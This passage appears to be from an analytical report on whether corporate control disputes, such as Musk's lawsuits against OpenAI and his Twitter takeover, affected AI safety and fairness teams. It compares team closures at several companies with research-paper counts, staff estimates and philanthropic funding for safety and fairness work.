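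Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July, so the company sued to enforce the deal. He completed the purchase on 27 October, before the case went to trial. On 4 November Twitter dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees, including all but one member of the META team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Joan Deitchman, a manager on the team, wrote that it had been working on algorithmic transparency and on giving users more choice over what the algorithm showed them.

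The team remained in place during the months of litigation, and its members lost their jobs eight days after the new owner took over. Twitter provided some transparency the following March by publishing parts of its recommendation code, but it had already dismissed most of the people best able to check the code for bias. Chowdhury later founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public testing of AI systems.

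Musk controlled xAI from the start, and nobody was trying to take it from him. The company is connected to a control dispute through Musk, who was suing OpenAI and bidding for it. Devin Kim says that most of xAI's safety team left after the company fired him in September 2025. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people in senior safety roles had left the already small team within a few weeks. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has published safety frameworks and reports on its models, but these do not give the number of people working on safety.

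### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru had co-written a paper arguing that large language models absorb prejudice from their training data and use a great deal of energy. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she said the company had fired her. Her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, searched her own work email for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

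Google kept the team but moved its work into a larger group under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. She said in 2021 that she planned to double the number of AI ethics researchers to 200, so more people may have been studying fairness at Google after the two dismissals than before. But Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs after challenging the company, and researchers who joined later would have known that. Gebru started an independent research institute a year after leaving.

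Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people in 2020. It helped product designers anticipate harm, and it once warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods by imitating their styles. Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 and dismissed them in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton obtained a recording of the 2022 meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice-president, explained the first cut. He said senior executives were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

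This is unusually direct evidence that competition was a cause, since a manager was explaining a decision to the people it affected. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it was increasing its investment in the field. It later reported that the number of employees working on responsible AI grew from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. Many of them worked on it only part-time, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 30 full-time specialists.

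Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after making cuts to it earlier that year. It moved most of the staff to generative AI and others to infrastructure, saying it wanted them closer to the development of its main products. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a dispute over control is very unlikely to have been the cause.

All three companies still do some safety and fairness work in 2026. Microsoft has specialists in its product teams as well as its central office, Google divides the work between its research arm and Google DeepMind, and Meta's safety and fairness staff appear to work mostly within the groups that build its models and products.

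| Team and date | Control dispute | Size | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI, 2020–21 | None | About 100 in the wider field | One leader resigned, the other broke security rules | Larger group under a new leader |
| Twitter META, 2022 | Musk's takeover | All but one dismissed | Heavy losses | Mostly ended |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2023 | None | About 30, then 7 | General layoffs | Central office and product teams |
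| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | None | Not published | Closer to products | Generative AI and infrastructure teams |
| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Board fight six months earlier, Musk's first suit | About 25 | Closer to model development | Other research teams |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Musk's second suit | Not published | Its senior adviser left | Other teams |
| xAI safety staff, 2025–26 | Musk's suit and bid for OpenAI | Small | Kim alleges retaliation | Unclear |
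| OpenAI Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Musk's second suit | 7 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| OpenAI Preparedness, July 2026 | Verdict two months earlier | Not published | Says it did not close the team | Specialists under the head of safety |

### Whether closures follow disputes

Six of the nine cases happened during a control dispute at the company or soon after one. But four of the six were at OpenAI, where almost any event would have fallen near a dispute. The boardroom fight ended in late November 2023, Musk's first suit ran from the end of February to June 2024, and his second ran from August 2024 to May 2026. If a closure counts when it comes during a dispute or within six months of its end, then any team OpenAI closed between November 2023 and the middle of November 2026 would count, whatever the reason for closing it.

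OpenAI also created teams during this period, including Mission Alignment, seven weeks after Musk sued for the second time. A list of closures leaves out new teams and teams that grew, so it can't show whether safety work rose or fell overall.

OpenAI had also lost safety staff before any of these fights. Mowshowitz quotes the New Yorker's account of how Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft in 2019. The top item was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. Amodei later found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He said Altman denied the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The argument over the deal led Amodei and several colleagues to leave in 2020 and start Anthropic, years before anyone sued.

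OpenAI's safety teams did not visibly recover after the trial ended. Within two months, the company lost its head of safety systems and reorganised the whole group. Chen's memo was not a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, because it came before OpenAI knew about the attack. The lack of visible recovery counts somewhat against the argument that the dispute diverted attention from safety work, though executives may have delayed an already planned reorganisation until after the trial.

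Comparing OpenAI with Google, Microsoft and Meta is difficult because the kind of work and the period also differ. The cases without a dispute all involve fairness teams and date from 2020 to 2023, while those at OpenAI mostly involve safety teams and date from 2024 onward. Microsoft, Meta and Twitter also made their cuts when much of the technology industry was laying off staff to save money. Only Twitter had a team doing mainly fairness work during a control dispute, and the company had both a new owner and heavy losses.

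The known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters pay more attention to famous companies in the middle of a dispute. If ten companies each close one team and five of those companies are in disputes, the closure rates are equal. But if reporters find all five closures at the companies in disputes and only two of the five elsewhere, closures will appear two and a half times as common at companies in disputes.

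OpenAI's exit agreements may have hidden some complaints. Until May 2024 they let the company take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never used it, but a researcher with valuable shares would have had good reason to leave quietly. Readers of Robinson's essay suspected instead that people raise moral objections only once they are rich. Money may well make it easier to speak out, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

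There are too few cases, and they differ too much, to calculate how much a control dispute raises the risk that a team will be closed. The Google, Microsoft and Meta cases show that companies can dismiss or scatter their specialists without a control dispute.

### Distraction or different people in charge

A dispute could harm a safety team by keeping executives too busy to support it. It could also remove the team's allies from power, or put someone in charge who doesn't want the team. The best-documented cases fit a change in power better than distraction.

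At Twitter, the lawsuit over the takeover must have occupied the company's leaders for months, but the META team was still there when it ended. Once Musk had the authority to dismiss the team's members, he did. At OpenAI, Sutskever's side lost the boardroom fight, and the Superalignment team no longer had the person who could argue for its computing power. The team was closed almost six months after Altman's return, with at least one quarterly budget in between. If managers had been too busy in November to consider the team's requests, they had time to do so by spring, but they kept turning them down.

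A quick settlement would protect safety work if control disputes did harm mainly through distraction, but it could be worse for safety than a long lawsuit if the harm depends on who ends up with power. Twitter's team, for example, would have been worse off if Musk had completed the purchase in July.

A change of control can also help safety. The fight over who would govern OpenAI led to the agreement with California, under which Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. He can oversee the company but doesn't manage its staff, so his appointment doesn't replace a research team.

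Executives at Microsoft and Meta broke up teams they had supported for years, without any change in who held power at either company. Google's managers likewise removed two people they had employed to criticise technology like Google's. Kim's account of xAI is similar, since he blames a supervisor whose position never depended on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What a closure does to the work

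A team's work can continue after the team is closed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, was on its Superalignment team when the company closed it. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was merging the team into others and that he would spend his remaining months there on safety work, such as helping to deploy watermarking. Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a chatbot's text so that software can recognise the text as the chatbot's.

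Aaronson's project continued after the team ended, but the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a working watermarking tool for about a year without releasing it. One reason was a survey in which nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text and a rival did not. A separate safety team might have argued harder for a release, but the commercial objection would have remained.

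Specialists who move into product teams see a model earlier and can change it while that is still easy, which is what Altman and Brockman meant by a feedback loop. A separate team may hear about a product only when it is nearly finished, and its advice is then easy to ignore. But embedded specialists often report to managers who want to launch on time, so a specialist who thinks a release should be delayed has to persuade the person who would miss the deadline.

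Dividing the work by subject creates a different problem. Constantin observed that after OpenAI's changes to Preparedness, no single team had a complete view of the risks. Someone who studies cyberattacks and someone who studies self-improving AI may each judge a model acceptable, even though its abilities in the two areas are dangerous together, because it can break into other computers and use them to improve itself. Jain could still notice the danger, since both people report to her, but that would depend on what they told her and how much time she had.

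## How money and people are divided between safety, fairness and the rest

Losing a team of 25 people could be a serious or minor setback, depending on how much safety and fairness work there is overall. Nobody keeps a full account of either. Researchers have counted papers, estimated staff numbers and added up grants, and their totals depend heavily on what they count as safety.

### Research papers

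*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was placed in one of four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The share classified as safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting the 2026 NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

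Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, used keywords instead and covered six conferences, including the same three. It counted 641 papers on security and safety in 2025 and 462 on fairness and bias, with some papers possibly counted in both categories. Papers on safety, fairness, privacy and transparency together made up about 8 percent of the total at the general conferences, a share that has stayed flat since 2019.

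One method therefore shows safety research growing 25-fold as a share of the field, while the other shows safety and related topics growing barely as fast as the field. The two methods differ most in the early years. For 2019, Stanford HAI counted 162 security and safety papers, while the language model identified nine. Keyword searches probably include a lot of older security research, such as work on tricking image classifiers, that has little to do with today's most capable systems.

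Two other counts use different definitions. Georgetown University researchers looked at AI papers of every kind from 2017 to 2022 and found that about 2 percent dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from leading companies and universities as safety or reliability research.

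| Papers covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research, 2017–22 | Safety, broadly defined | About 2% |
| Three conferences, 2025 | Safety, with fairness and reliability counted separately | 6.1% |
| General conferences, 2025 | Safety, fairness, privacy and transparency | About 8% |
| Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

Anyone claiming that a dispute reduced safety research would have to define safety research the same way before and after the dispute, because changing the definition can multiply the estimated amount by six.

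Little of the safety research published at these conferences comes from companies in disputes. OpenAI employees helped write 74 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available, or about 3 percent. In 2026 only 150 of 954 papers were linked to any of the specialist safety organisations and funders that the researchers tracked, so most of the growth comes from people with no stake in who runs OpenAI. But conference papers leave out a great deal of safety work, including internal tests of unreleased models, which only the companies can do.

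### Staff and company budgets

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical safety work such as policy, according to an estimate based on the staff of known organisations. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The 25 or so people on OpenAI's Superalignment team would be about 4 percent of the 2025 technical total, though many stayed in the field after the team closed.

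Headcounts also depend on definitions. Microsoft counted more than 400 employees as working on responsible AI in 2023, most of whom can't be among the 600.

Fairness work has no comparable estimate. The people who do it work in civil rights groups, law schools, universities and companies' compliance departments, and many also work on subjects unrelated to AI. A lawyer who brings one case about hiring software and nine about other kinds of discrimination would be hard to count.

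No leading AI company appears to publish regular figures for its safety staff or the computing power it gives them. Stanford HAI reports that the companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, partly because they disclosed so little about computing power. The best figures come from leaks. Former insiders said, for example, that 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power went to its Superalignment team.

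There is more information about large businesses in general, most of which use AI rather than build it. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 22 percent of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion had budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $50 million is 0.17 percent of revenue. The survey included legal services in this spending, so some of the money may go to lawyers.

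### Ratings of company practice

Outsiders can judge what a company does about safety even if they can't see its safety budget. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They used public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

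The index's reviewers graded existential safety and current harms separately. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for existential safety, while for current harms Anthropic got a B− and OpenAI a C. How well a company did therefore depends partly on which kind of safety the reader cares about most. The current harms category is much broader than fairness, and the reviewers' comments on it included criticism of military contracts. The index has no separate grade for discrimination.

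Several people involved in the index had been on the other side of OpenAI's legal fight with Musk. OpenAI had subpoenaed the institute. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, had been Musk's paid expert at the trial, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which had supported Musk's request to block the restructuring. The panel does not seem to have favoured Musk, since OpenAI came second in the index and his own company failed.

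The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits, in some cases citing what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described voluntary safeguards eroding before governments had replaced them. Only OpenAI was in a major fight over control, so competition explains four rivals retreating at once better than one company's lawsuit does.

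### Outside money for safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

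The field depends heavily on Open Philanthropy. Among the conference papers, 120 safety papers credited it, while ten credited the next most common philanthropic funder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* described an industry-backed fund of a little over $10 million. Any total for the field is probably too low because, as the *AI safety funder bulletin* notes, some grants are never made public.

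Governments also pay for safety work. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Stanford HAI found that more countries had since set up similar institutes.

All this is small beside investment in AI itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers in May, reports that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. That would be at least about $450 billion, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be roughly 0.2 percent of it. The true share for safety must be higher because companies also spend on it, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

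Future funding may depend on how well AI companies do. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported a forecast by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only part of that would go to safety. Anthropic has since gone public, but OpenAI has not.

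A control dispute could therefore harm safety work far more by delaying a share sale than by running up legal bills. If OpenAI's sale accounts for half of Berger's $40 billion and donors give 2 percent of that to safety, a six-month delay would postpone $200 million of safety funding. Musk's suit threatened the sale, but there is no good evidence that it caused a delay. Funding from share sales also gives safety groups a financial interest in the success of companies they are supposed to scrutinise.

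### Outside money for fairness

Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations, is one of the larger funders on the fairness side. In 2025 it promised $500 million over five years, which would average $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants to help communities shape how AI affects education, work and culture.

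That comparison is unreliable. Some of Humanity AI's money will go to museums, schools and artists, whose projects may have little to do with unjust treatment. Foundations that have funded civil rights and labour campaigns for decades now support work on biased algorithms through the same programmes, and nobody has separated out the AI portion, so fairness funding could fall by a fifth without anyone noticing. Stanford HAI also says that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness over time does not exist.

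### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, which kept control of the company after the restructuring, could change these totals by itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which valued its stake in the company at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02 percent of the stake's value. It gave $40.5 million of that to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026).

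Its giving has grown quickly since then. By early December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the foundation's programme on the risks of AI was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He did not say how much each area would get. The biological work includes protective equipment and systems for cleaning indoor air, which would help against any pandemic. It counts as AI safety work only if the term covers defences against misuse as well as work on the models.

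Other large grants are for health and public services. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) set out a plan to bring better weather forecasts to 100 million farmers. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a joint programme for cities.

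| Programme | Amount | Safety or fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | Mostly safety |
| Health datasets | Over $125 million | Neither |
| First life sciences grants | $100 million | Neither |
| Weather forecasts for small farmers | $60 million | Fairness, if it includes sharing AI's benefits |
| Community nonprofits, 2026 | $50 million | Fairness, on the same condition |
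| City services, with Rockefeller | $50 million | Fairness, on the same condition |

These programmes account for only about half of the $1 billion, and the resilience figure may have grown since Zaremba wrote. On the published figures, about an eighth of the money is for safety. The fairness grants mostly help people use AI. Under a broad definition, fairness work includes both helping a farmer get a forecast and checking whether a lender's software rejects Black applicants, but this list includes little funding for the second.

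### Whether safety and fairness compete

If safety and fairness draw on the same people and money, a dispute that drew attention to one could harm the other. Researchers in the two fields mostly work apart. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. More than 80 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics, the field that includes fairness. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

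Some of that separation would occur by chance. If researchers picked partners at random, and the fields had the relative sizes that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, about 51 percent of collaborations would be within one field, well below the observed 80 percent. But people who rarely write papers together need not be rivals, and Bristow and colleagues found that they agree on a good deal of policy.

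Paper counts show little sign of competition between safety and fairness research. At the six conferences Stanford HAI tracks, fairness papers nearly doubled from 212 in 2023 to 408 in 2024, and security and safety papers from 276 to 521. In 2025, security and safety papers grew by 23 percent and fairness papers by 13 percent.

The picture is worse for fairness inside companies. Strauss and colleagues found that the big AI developers were focusing more on alignment and pre-release testing, and less on bias. In the McKinsey survey, the share of businesses actively reducing fairness risks fell from 29 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025, while the share working on cybersecurity risks rose from 53 to 61 percent. Managers with a fixed budget may have moved money from fairness to cybersecurity, or dropped fairness for political reasons after the change of government in Washington. The survey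 can't separate these explanations, but a lawsuit between Musk and Altman is unlikely to have made businesses such as insurers and supermarkets stop checking their software for bias.

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and budget on the risks of serious misuse and loss of control.

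Some funders support both safety and fairness work. Humanity AI's founding plan included security as well as labour and democracy, and the OpenAI Foundation pays for model safety and community groups. Neither has published enough to show whether larger grants for one kind of work have meant smaller grants for the other. The OpenAI Foundation spends well under 1 percent of its assets, so it could increase both.

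Safety and fairness can also conflict in the design of a model. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training a model to do better on one measure, such as privacy, made it do worse on another, such as fairness. Engineers then have to choose however much money they have, though a bigger budget might help them find a method with a smaller trade-off.

### What a legal bill would buy

The estimate of $400 million over two years for OpenAI's legal costs in Musk v. Altman is deliberately high. The table compares it with a bill of $40 million, which may be closer to the truth, and with the roughly $1 million that OpenAI wants from xAI in the trade secrets case. Stan reported the $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

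| What the money would buy | $1 million | $40 million | $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grants the size of Redwood's ($36 million) | 0.03 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Share of Coefficient Giving's 2025 safety total ($351 million) | 0.3% | 11% | 114% |
| Humanity AI's open call for grants ($10 million) | 0.1 | 4 | 40 |
| Average OpenAI Foundation community grant in 2026 (about $307,000) | 3 | 130 | 1,300 |

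Even the amount in the middle column is a lot of money for independent safety groups, and it is even larger relative to the budgets of groups working on fairness. Critics have a point when they consider what else the money spent on a trial like this could have funded. The smaller lawsuits cost very little by comparison.

But any money OpenAI saved on legal costs would have stayed at the company, where the "code red" memo suggests that ChatGPT would have been among the first priorities. A shortage of cash, rather than legal costs, limited the OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2025. It started that year with only about $14 million on hand, and most of its wealth is in shares of a company that has yet to go public. Musk's legal bill is even less likely to have come out of safety funding, since he was paying it himself and owns a competing AI company.

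Money also can't produce trained researchers immediately. At $500,000 per person per year, including computing costs, $400 million would pay for 400 researchers for two years. That is two-thirds of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 estimate, and an employer hiring that many at once would mostly take them from other safety teams. Coefficient Giving, which has the money, says it puts impact ahead of giving money away when the two conflict.

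### Figures that span the disputes

Several of these measures cover the years when OpenAI's disputes were at their height, from the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 to the verdict in May 2026.

| Year | Safety share of papers, three conferences | Security and safety papers, six conferences | Fairness papers, six conferences | Coefficient Giving's safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
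| 2023 | 1.5% | 276 | 212 | – |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 521 | 408 | $168 million |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 641 | 462 | $351 million |
| 2026 | 8.3% | – | – | Over $1 billion expected |

Every column rises very fast. The disputes could still have slowed the growth of research or philanthropy across the field, since nobody knows how fast the numbers would have risen without them. The growth is more likely due to the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 than to the disputes, because ChatGPT gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to study and donors a reason to worry about it.

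The 2026 papers can't show any effect of the trial, because they were submitted by the end of January and the trial started in late April. Most papers written during the trial will appear at conferences in late 2026 and 2027.

The company ratings come closer to testing whether the lawsuit diverted attention from safety. The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026, about two weeks after the verdict. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, to C, while Anthropic, which had no trial, stayed at C+. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's score as 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Seven people chose the grades by judgement, so a gap of 0.02 points is too small to attribute to the lawsuit.

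The clearest change is in the OpenAI Foundation's giving, which rose from about $41 million in 2025 to $1 billion in approved grants over eight months of 2026, after the restructuring closed. Negotiations with Microsoft and two attorneys general had delayed the restructuring for much of 2025. If it had closed a year sooner, the foundation might also have started its safety grants a year sooner. A year's delay to $130 million of grants is a bigger loss than anything the subpoenas caused. But the original plan might have given the nonprofit a smaller stake, so a quicker deal could also have left it with less to give.
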